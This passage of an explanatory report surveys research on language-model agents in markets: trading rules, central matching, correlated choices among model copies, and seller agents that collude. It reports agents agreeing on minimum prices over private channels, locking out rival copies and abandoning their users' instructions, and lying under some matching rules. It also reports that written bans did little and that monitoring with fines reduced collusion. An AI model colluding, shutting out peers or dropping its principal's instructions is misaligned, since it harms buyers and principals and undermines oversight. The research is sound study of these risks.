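Averaged over the models, the best rule beats the worst by 32 percentage points, a larger gap than the 24 points between the best model (GPT-5, with 81%) and the worst (Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 57%), averaged over the rules. A small model under a good rule can also outperform a larger one under a bad rule. GPT-5 mini realised 92% in the call market, while GPT-5 realised only 57% when bargaining in pairs.

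Part of the gap between rules comes from random pairing rather than from how the agents behave. Random pairing sometimes matches the buyer willing to pay the most with the most expensive seller. Even if every pair with a worthwhile sale completed it, the average surplus would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. Who meets whom therefore accounts for about half of the difference between the call market and bargaining in pairs. Gemini achieved 81% of the maximum in pairs, close to the 84% possible on average under random pairing.

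The trading rules also determined which side gained more. Buyers received 84% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices received the smaller share, perhaps because its members were competing with one another. A principal might therefore gain more from choosing the right kind of marketplace than from buying a better agent.

### Central matching instead of negotiation

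Some markets, such as school admissions, don't use prices to decide who is matched with whom. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with central matching rules in markets with five agents on each side. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and played job seekers and companies, pupils and high schools, or parents and nurseries.

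The best-known rule is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962. In a job market where each company has one vacancy, it works like this:

1. Each job seeker submits a ranking of the companies, and the procedure sends an application to each one's first choice.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected applicant applies to the next company on their list. A company that gets a better applicant drops the one it was keeping.
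4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional matches become final.

Suppose Dina and Emil both rank company X first, Y second and Z third, while Farah ranks Y first, X second and Z third. X prefers Farah to Emil and Emil to Dina. Y prefers Dina to Farah and Farah to Emil. In the first round, X keeps Emil and rejects Dina. Dina applies to Y, which drops Farah. Farah applies to X, which drops Emil. Emil then applies to Y, which rejects him, and he ends up at Z.

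This result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than their current match. But Dina is at Y and would prefer X, while Farah is at X and would prefer Y. Swapping them would help both and leave Emil at Z. The result would then no longer be stable, because X would rather have Emil than Dina, and Emil would rather work at X than at Z.

Hoshino and colleagues call an outcome efficient if no applicant can be made better off without making another applicant worse off. This differs from the share of surplus realised, which requires prices. Random serial dictatorship, a simple rule in which applicants choose one after another in random order, always produces an efficient outcome. The rule does not take the companies' preferences into account, so its results are often unstable.

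| Outcome | Negotiation, partners assigned at random | Negotiation, applicants choose whom to approach | Best central rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | at most 60% of runs | mostly below 70% | at least 86% (deferred acceptance) |
| Efficient for applicants | at most 46% of runs | mostly below 70% | at least 99% (random serial dictatorship) |

The ranges cover different markets and models. In a few of them, agents who could choose whom to approach negotiated a stable outcome nearly every time. The central rules also left less room for error, because they needed only one decision from each applicant and none from the companies, whereas either side could make mistakes during 30 rounds of negotiation.

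Under deferred acceptance, applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences, but people often do it anyway. In the two market set-ups that matched an earlier experiment with people, the agents reported truthfully 95% of the time, while the human participants did so about 55% of the time. Under random serial dictatorship, the agents were truthful at least 99% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people.

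The agents were less reliable under more complicated rules. Telling the truth is also the best strategy under top trading cycles, the procedure that could have improved the book exchange in Project Swap, but Gemini's rate of truth-telling was usually only 70% to 90%. Under the "Boston" rule, where a company's first acceptance is final and lying can help an applicant, many agents lied and often got a better match. Other applicants bore some of the losses.

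The agents sometimes named a rule in their reasoning, although the prompts hadn't named it. They may have recognised textbook procedures from their training data, in which case a new rule might not work as well until people had written about it. Every agent also knew everyone's preferences, which made strategic lying easier than usual.

### A town where prices barely moved

Agents also do not always adjust prices when a market's rules allow it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and shopped, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set.

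The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busy runs, but total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items in both cases. Revenue rose by about 1.05 million rupees and wages by about 7,000, so less than 1% of the extra revenue went to wages.

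Regmi and colleagues point out that the simulation's design made prices sticky. Agents used the price-setting tool for only about 18 of roughly 28,000 actions per run, and the researchers did not test whether reminding owners would have changed this. They also studied only one town. Replacing the model behind all the agents lowered the median agent's wealth by 23%, so another model might also have set prices differently.

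Some language-model economies are more responsive than the town. *SimCity* (2025), another simulation, reproduced several standard economic patterns, including the tendency of people to buy less when prices rise and the link between unemployment and inflation. But the town shows that such economies may be unresponsive by default, so an organiser who wants prices to follow demand may have to build that into the rules, for example by having software reprice goods that sell out.

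### What rules can replace, and what they cost

Good rules can make up for a lot of weak bargaining, especially when they leave the agents little to decide. In a call market, an agent only has to name one sensible price. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised only 64% of the surplus in that market, and the sealed auctions that worked well with rankings lost a third of the surplus with Grok 4.7 once the agents knew the limits. An organiser would have to test a rule with the models its customers use, and retest it when those models change.

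Some central rules require much more information than others. A fixed price requires only a yes or no from each side. A sealed auction requires one price, which need not be the agent's true limit. Deferred acceptance requires a full ranking. The mediator in the swapping experiment worked best with everyone's exact values. With only rankings, it did worse than direct negotiation, so in that case protecting privacy measurably worsened the results.

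Negotiation isn't private either. The shopping agents that Alavi and Nozari tested gave away a lot of information. A central operator could protect principals better by keeping that information from the other side, but it would also hold everyone's limits in one place. If it sold those limits or used them to set its own prices, principals would have good reason to stop reporting them truthfully, and the rule would lose much of its benefit.

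These mechanisms are also less flexible than bargaining. A call market works for interchangeable goods such as electricity or standard parts, but not for a broken folding bicycle that only one person is selling. Under deferred acceptance, participants can't trade a higher salary for a later start date unless somebody lists every combination in advance. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that even auctions designed to make honesty the best strategy guarantee this only in restricted settings. For unusual goods and contracts with many terms, principals will still depend on how well their agents bargain.

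## Copies of one model making the same choice

In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, sellers who learned everyone's limits all raised their asking prices, and many sales failed. Copies of a model can also make the same choice when price isn't involved. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples. When 30 copies of a model started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working version of the code) the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all betray, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once, which badly reduced their rewards.

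In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. Asking more often helps an agent only while the others don't do the same. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

The agents in these examples shared a task as well as a model, and Anthropic did not compare them with people or with a mix of models. The examples therefore show that copies of a model made the same choice, but not how much of that agreement was due to the shared model.

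### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Copies of a model can also have conflicting goals. Anthropic gave three copies access to the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use, and none of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each of several Claude models, for up to four hours a run, and sorted the results into four outcomes:

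- **Truce.** All three agents agreed on how to end the conflict.
- **Force.** One agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent gave up.
- **No settlement.** The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to obstruct them in return. Runs with Mythos 5 still ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not bring restraint.

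Every run used three copies of one model, so the use of copies can't by itself explain why some models nearly always reached a truce and others rarely did. The outcome depended on which tendencies the copies shared. Runs with three different models would show whether copies reach a truce more easily.

A truce can also leave some principals with nothing. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust, a fast language, favoured the contest partly because it expected to win. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. Somebody had to lose in that case, but an agent that concedes so readily in a price negotiation could give up money its principal might have kept.

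### Identical demands

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models using tests that include the Nash demand game. In this game, two agents simultaneously name the share of 100 they want. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

As in the Hawk–Dove example, two copies that always demand 60 never agree, while two that always demand 50 agree at once. The copies are equally similar in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the amount they demand.

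Roles can prevent the deadlock. If a model demands 60 as a seller and 40 as a buyer, its copies agree every time, and sellers do better than buyers. In the supply-contract experiment, copies of Qwen3-Max also split the surplus unevenly by role, but buyers got 91% of it.

If nothing distinguishes the two agents, they can choose at random between demanding 60 and demanding 40. In equilibrium, each demands 60 a third of the time, one negotiation in nine fails, and their combined payoff averages 80 out of 100. This is better than certain deadlock, but they would have received the full 100 if both habitually demanded 50.

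In practice, models seem to earn more when they bargain with similar models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 models play five rounds of this game for a dollar a round, in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself. They also measured how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same texts internally. Estimated earnings were 14% to 30% higher at complete similarity than at no similarity, depending on the texts used. The size of the gap between the two players' demands did not explain this difference. Players saw each other's demand and reasoning after every round, so similar models may have found it easier to adapt to each other.

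Quick agreement can still waste value if the two sides need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents divided shared resources between projects with unequal needs, and both asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse joint result than the agents could have reached.

### The arithmetic of correlated error

Suppose that each of *n* agents misjudges a price by an amount with standard deviation *s*, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *ns*² from the agents individually plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

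*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

With *s* = $10 and *n* = 10,000, the standard deviation of the average error is $0.10 if the errors are independent (*r* = 0) and about $4.47 if *r* = 0.2. Adding agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so 10,000 agents with *r* = 0.2 average out their mistakes no better than five independent ones would. The standard deviation of the total error over all 10,000 deals rises from $1,000 to about $44,700.

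A correlation of 0.2 means a fifth of the variance comes from a common cause, such as every copy misreading the same news about used-car prices.

Correlated errors also make deadlock less likely when two copies of a model bargain with each other. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each estimate a fair price and refuse to move far from it. If each estimate's error has a standard deviation of *s* = $10 and the two errors have correlation *r*, the gap between the estimates has a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). This is $14.14 if the errors are independent and $6.32 if *r* = 0.8. However, thousands of pairs may agree on the wrong price at the same time.

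### Sameness by default and sameness that pays

Agents may give the same answer out of habit or because they expect to gain by it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking 16 models and 301 people to name an example from each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer. Another was promised a reward for matching a randomly chosen participant of the same kind, and a third for giving a different answer from that participant. Ballestero and colleagues call matching without a reward "primary monoculture" and any change in matching in response to a reward "strategic monoculture".

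| How often two answers matched | Copies of one model | All model pairs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The models adjusted their choices to the incentives. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their choices when nothing depended on matching and 78.8% when matching was rewarded. When differing was rewarded, the models often wrote, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, but copies of the same model still matched far more often than people did.

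The rewards may not account for the whole drop from 58% to 27%, because only the models in the two reward groups had instructions to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that instruction to the version without a reward, matching between copies fell to 45%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents that make the same choice do worse in situations that reward spreading out. Ballestero and colleagues describe two employers who can each judge applicants by their CVs or by their cover letters, which are equally informative. If the employers use different documents, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive. If both use the same one, they make the same mistakes about the same people, and 69% of their hires are highly productive. Buyers' agents have a similar problem if they all approach one seller and ignore others who are just as good.

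A price negotiation is different because the two demands have to be compatible, but don't have to match or differ. Ballestero and colleagues make this distinction about the car sale, where the agents' results were no more uniform than people's.

### How conventions form and how a minority overturns them

Copies could also develop a shared habit by interacting with one another. Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each proposes a name, and both score if the names match. No agent sees the whole population, but the agents often settle on one name.

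Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of 24 copies of one model choose from a list of ten names. Six of the 12 models had formed a convention by 50 meetings (about four per agent), the earliest point at which the test could detect one, while a classical simulation of the game took a median of 2,076. In five of those six models, the first 20 meetings were all matches because every agent chose the first name on the list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings but still ended up with the same name.

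Much of the agreement therefore existed before the agents met. Copies of a bargaining agent might likewise start with the same idea of a normal split, without having to develop it through trade.

Agents may also follow a majority when they gain nothing by it. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024) describes a "majority force" that pulls agents towards the most popular choice and weakens as the group grows. In the experiments, each agent saw what all the others had chosen from two meaningless options and then chose again. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that groups stopped reaching consensus at around 30 agents with Llama 3 70B and around 80 with GPT-4o, while groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached it. In a market, this pull would require agents to see one another's choices, which they can do when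 prices are public but not when they negotiate in private.

How quickly agents agree also depends on who deals with whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents, using the probabilities with which four older models choose between two words. With one model, agents that had four fixed partners took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents that could meet anyone, while agents with 16 fixed partners took at most 1.8 times as long.

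A committed minority, whose members never change their choice, can overturn an established convention. The size it needs depends on its members' positions in the network. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median size needed was 3% of the population when the minority held the best-connected positions, 16% when its members were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. Experiments with people have put the required size at around 25%.

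The threshold also varies with the model and the convention. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, two models dropped their convention when faced with a minority of 20%, five did so only at 30% or more, and two kept theirs even at 40%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that in one model a minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took a group of more than 63%.

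Because its agents deal with thousands of buyers, a large retailer might be able to change what other agents treat as a normal split. The percentages from the naming game don't carry over directly, because agents in that game gain equally whichever word they settle on, while buyers lose money under a convention that favours sellers.

### Whether different users make agents different

Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions from 30 identical agents, and the car sale showed that principals' instructions can change results a great deal. But a difference in context leads agents to choose differently only if it is relevant to the choice.

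*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* tested how 50 copies of a GPT model chose between two roads. Each copy had its own sensitivity to lost time and its own record of recent journeys. Even so, when the daily tip about the less-crowded road came with a warning that other drivers might switch to it, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

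Ballestero and colleagues tried to make copies more varied by giving them personas based on the age, occupation and other traits of 50 human participants. The copies then behaved more like people, but they still made the same choice significantly more often than people did when different choices were rewarded.

In a market, news that a product is about to run short might act like the traffic warning. Most agents could go to the same sellers at once, even if their principals had little else in common.

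### Mixing models

Using several models weakens the correlation. In Ballestero's experiment, when giving different answers was rewarded, answers matched 8% of the time across all model pairs, compared with 27% for copies of one model. In the pricing example, suppose the 10,000 agents are spread evenly over five models whose errors are unrelated. The standard deviation of the average error falls from $4.47 to $2.00. If the errors of agents on different models still have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because developers train the models on similar text, it falls only to $3.47.

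A mixture can also benefit some participants more than others. When 15 agents shared the two roads with five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. Their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. A principal whose agent differs from the majority could gain in the same way. This gives principals a reason to choose a less popular model if they can see how the popular one performs.

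Agents running on the same model spread out when they received different information. In groups of 20 agents, the average journey took 71 minutes when all received only the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the warning. It took 65 minutes when five received the warning and the other 15 received the travel times, because the warned agents avoided the road that too many of the others chose.

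*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that model diversity and reinforcement learning increased overload when agents competed for a scarce resource. When the resource was abundant, they reduced overload to almost nothing.

### Deliberate randomness

Copies can also spread out by choosing at random, but language models need help to do it. Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies matched 12% of the time with this method, compared with 26% when the same models were only rewarded for differing. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is, also reduced matching, but it did so even when the models were rewarded for matching.

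Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested a simpler aid, a random number that some agents received with no instructions on how to use it. Nine agents each had one job to send to one of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two, so at most eight jobs could succeed. All the agents had evidence that the larger server had just recovered from a failure.

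| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Without a number, the Sol agents all chose the larger server and left the smaller one idle. With different numbers, their average came close to 7.40, the highest possible if agents choose independently with the same probability. Sol chose the larger server about equally often whether the agents in a group had the same number (160 of 216 decisions) or different numbers (158). The improvement came from having fewer groups in which every agent made the same choice, which an average over individual agents would not show.

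The agents' numbers had no effect on Haiku's choices and almost none on Luna's. An explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server raised Haiku's average to 7.33 jobs. The same rule lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the agents who were free to choose also went to the smaller server. Developers would therefore have to test such a rule on each model. Crowding onto the larger server did no harm when only six jobs were left, because that server could process them all.

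Agents given the same input can still make the same choice when told to choose at random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), groups of four agents did best when about a third of them took part in a task. Groups whose members shared an identifier missed this target by more than groups with private identifiers. With GPT-6.1 Sol, sharing an identifier raised the average squared distance from the target by 0.17, the same increase that the formula for correlated error gives when agents' choices go from independent to identical. Telling the agents to choose at random reduced this increase to 0.12.

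In bargaining, randomness is safest for choices that don't affect the terms of a deal. A buyer's agent can pick at random among equally good sellers, or vary when it approaches them, which spreads demand without hurting its principal. Random price demands make some talks fail, as in the example with demands of 60 and 40, so agents need some other way to settle on compatible demands. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common practices, although in Anthropic's own pricing game, sellers' agents that had a private channel used it to agree on minimum prices.

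## Sellers' agents that stop competing

A buyer's strongest leverage is usually the option of buying from another seller. If a buyer will pay up to $100 for a bicycle and two sellers would each accept $60, the buyer can take each seller's offer to the other and ask for less, and the price should end up close to $60. This may be why buyers got most of the surplus when sellers posted the prices in Chupilkin's experiment. If both sellers' agents hold out for $95, the buyer gains nothing by switching sellers, and even a very capable buyer's agent has little leverage.

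Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by not undercutting one another. Collusion is explicit if they communicate and agree to do this, and tacit if they never communicate but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them $10. Every day, 80 customers would pay up to $20 for it and another 20 would pay up to $14. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Competition should push the price down to about $10, which would give customers nearly all of the possible surplus of $880 a day.

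If both shops charge $20, each sells 40 lamps and makes a profit of $400 a day. Customers gain nothing, but efficiency is still 91%, because the 20 lost sales would each have added only $4 of value.

A shop that cuts its price to $19 sells 80 lamps and earns $720 that day, a gain of $320. Whether the cut pays off depends on the other shop:

- If the other shop matches the $19 price the next day, each earns $360 a day, which is $40 less than before. The gain is gone after eight days.
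- If the other shop drops its price to $10, the first shop loses $400 a day and is worse off by the end of the next day.

A shop that expects either response may keep its price at $20 even if the shops have no agreement. Software can make this more likely by responding faster. If customers arrive evenly around the clock and the other shop matches the cut within an hour, the shop that cut first gains only about $13.

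### The first experiments with language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The products were similar but not identical, so a lower price attracted many but not all customers. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being software. The agents could not exchange messages.

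Prices rose well above the competitive level with both prompts tested. One prompt simply repeated that profit was the goal, and profits came close to what a single owner of both firms would have earned. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

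The pattern persists in newer models. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents charged an average of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Their profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Buyers' agents can also stop competing. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. When the prompt stressed winning, they bid almost the full value. When it stressed that low bids bring higher profits, each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value.

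### What weakens tacit collusion

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seller agents on DeepSeek-R1 and varied them one feature at a time. A patient agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while a short-sighted one pursued only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
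| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Three sellers took longer to coordinate than two but reached higher prices, while five did not sustain high prices. Prices also stayed close to competitive levels when a language model faced Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns by trial and error.

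Telling agents to care less about the future does not always lower prices. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price barely changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

The software around a model can matter as much as its instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high against their own copies. When agents saw only a summary of past results and periodically chose a probability for each possible price, their prices against their own copies moved towards the competitive level.

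### Sellers that can send messages

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The five-seller result from Keppo and colleagues may therefore be weak evidence about sellers that can talk to one another.

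When the agents had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the cent. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but doesn't give the prices. Competing sellers with equal costs would also match prices, but at a price close to cost, so the matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimum prices.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, could choose to send messages. Sellers proposed minimum asking prices and took turns at making the best sale. Another model, o3, read the records and rated how anticompetitive each agent's conduct was. The share of games with a rating of at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

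These ratings probably overstate the harm to buyers. Some of the highest ratings went to a buyer and a seller who arranged a trade between themselves, which is close to ordinary bargaining. For example, an ask of 40 and a bid of 64 would produce a price of 52. The prompts also told the agents that they were purely execution algorithms and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less likely to consider whether their conduct was legal.

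### Whether the sellers have to be alike

Copies of a model often make the same choice, so they might find a common price more easily than different models would. Most of the evidence suggests that collusion doesn't depend on the agents being copies of the same model.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), competing firms divided up a market for several products without communicating. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with two firms and two products, and graded the collusion in each run from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Average grades ranged from 2.8 to 3.2 when both firms used the same model, and from 2.9 to 3.6 when they used models from different companies. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found that groups of sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude.

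Copies of the same model can also keep prices high without behaving identically. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms all used GPT-4 but produced different amounts, and the leading firms did the most to keep prices up, by cutting their output.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, made a much fuller comparison. Each market had four sellers, each running on one of four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Either all four sellers used the same model, two models had two sellers each, or every seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, with no messages between sellers.

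In the table, 0% extra profit is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Efficiency is the sum of the buyers' and sellers' gains that Lee reports, divided by the largest total the market could produce. It would be 86% at the monopoly price. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the end.

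| Sellers' models | Extra profit | Average price | Efficiency | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 67% | 19 of 20 |
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 89% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 96% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 40% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 83% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 93% | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 96% | 16 of 20 |
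| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 71% | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 91% | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 92% | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 2% | 1.41 | 97% | 5 of 20 |

Sellers captured an average of 40% of the extra profit in same-model markets and 31% in mixed-model markets, but the difference could be due to chance. Leaving out the market with four different models roughly halves the gap. The two-model markets averaged 36%, and each model is equally represented in that average and the same-model average.

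Buyers did benefit from mixing, however. The average price was 2.08 in same-model markets, 1.77 in two-model markets and 1.41 with all four models. This benefit is largely hidden in the profit measure because GPT sellers in GPT-only markets raised their prices so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers and earned less than competing firms would. Mixing GPT with other models usually brought prices back down. Excluding markets with GPT, the average price was 1.90 with one model and 1.82 with two, so most of the benefit came from mixing GPT with other models.

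#### Who sets the price and who profits

Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in every run, and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before both models mostly stopped responding to rivals. A market with Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price. Adding two Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market raised the extra profit from 24% to 73%.

The sellers' being copies of the same model visibly affected four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, where prices stayed at the shared opening price of 3.00. This was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described the result as stable cooperation, although it hurt both sides.

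Stability depended mainly on whether GPT was present. Two-model markets without GPT settled in 50 of 60 runs, while those with GPT settled in only 6 of 60, because GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices and the other sellers kept responding.

The sellers that kept prices high earned less than rivals that slightly undercut them. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. DeepSeek sellers earned 87% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn per firm, compared with 59% for Gemini sellers. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

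A principal may therefore prefer an agent that slightly undercuts a high-priced rival. If every principal chose such an agent, no seller would keep its price high, and the DeepSeek-only market suggests that most of the extra profit would disappear. Lee did not test markets where three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another. Such tests would help show whether principals would gain by switching models one at a time.

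The market with four different models is the clearest evidence that variety can protect buyers, but it is only one combination. Its result could be due to the number of different models or to having only one Gemini seller. The models were also cheap and ran with as little reasoning as their providers allow, so the ranking may not hold for other models.

### Buyers who can bargain back

Most of these experiments replace the buyers with a formula that calculates how much each seller sells at the posted prices, so nobody asks for a discount, plays one seller off against another or waits for a better offer. The double auctions do include buyers, but those buyers bid in a central market and cannot hold a long negotiation with each seller.

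Private bargaining could make tacit collusion harder. Suppose one lamp shop keeps its listed price at $20 but quietly gives $1 off to any agent that asks. The other shop sees only a drop in its sales, which could have another cause, so it may not know there is a price cut to match. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues is consistent with this, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less access to past prices.

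A buyer's agent could undo this protection by quoting the discount to the other shop. This pressures that shop to offer a better price, but also reveals that its rival is undercutting it. If buyers' agents routinely share the offers they receive, sellers may conclude that their discounts won't stay secret and stop giving them. An experiment could test this by letting buyers' agents bargain in private and varying whether they can prove what another seller offered.

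The simulated sellers also face no new competitors. If both lamp shops charged $20, a third could open at $15 and attract all their customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list among their study's limits that sellers cannot enter or leave the market. Collusion would be easier to sustain in markets that are slow or expensive to enter, such as airlines, than among people selling used bicycles online.

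Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. Companies are now starting to use language models for pricing too. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

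### Antitrust law

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it applies more readily to messages that set a minimum price than to sellers who only watch one another's prices. It is much less clear how the law applies when firms independently buy pricing agents that avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant might have acted in good faith. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not, although GPT-4 agents had done something very similar in their experiments.

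US officials have indicated that using a model will not excuse a firm. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department has also brought a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues describe the case as targeting information sharing between competitors, and argue that their result on unequal access to data supports that approach.

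Written rules have done little in experiments unless something enforced them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of their market:

- With no rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion.
- With a written ban in the agents' prompts, 44% did.
- With software that monitored output and imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, 6% did.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that warnings often did not stop sellers' agents from colluding. Experiments with no penalties may overstate collusion under active enforcement. But the monitoring software had data on every firm's output in every round, which a competition authority rarely has.

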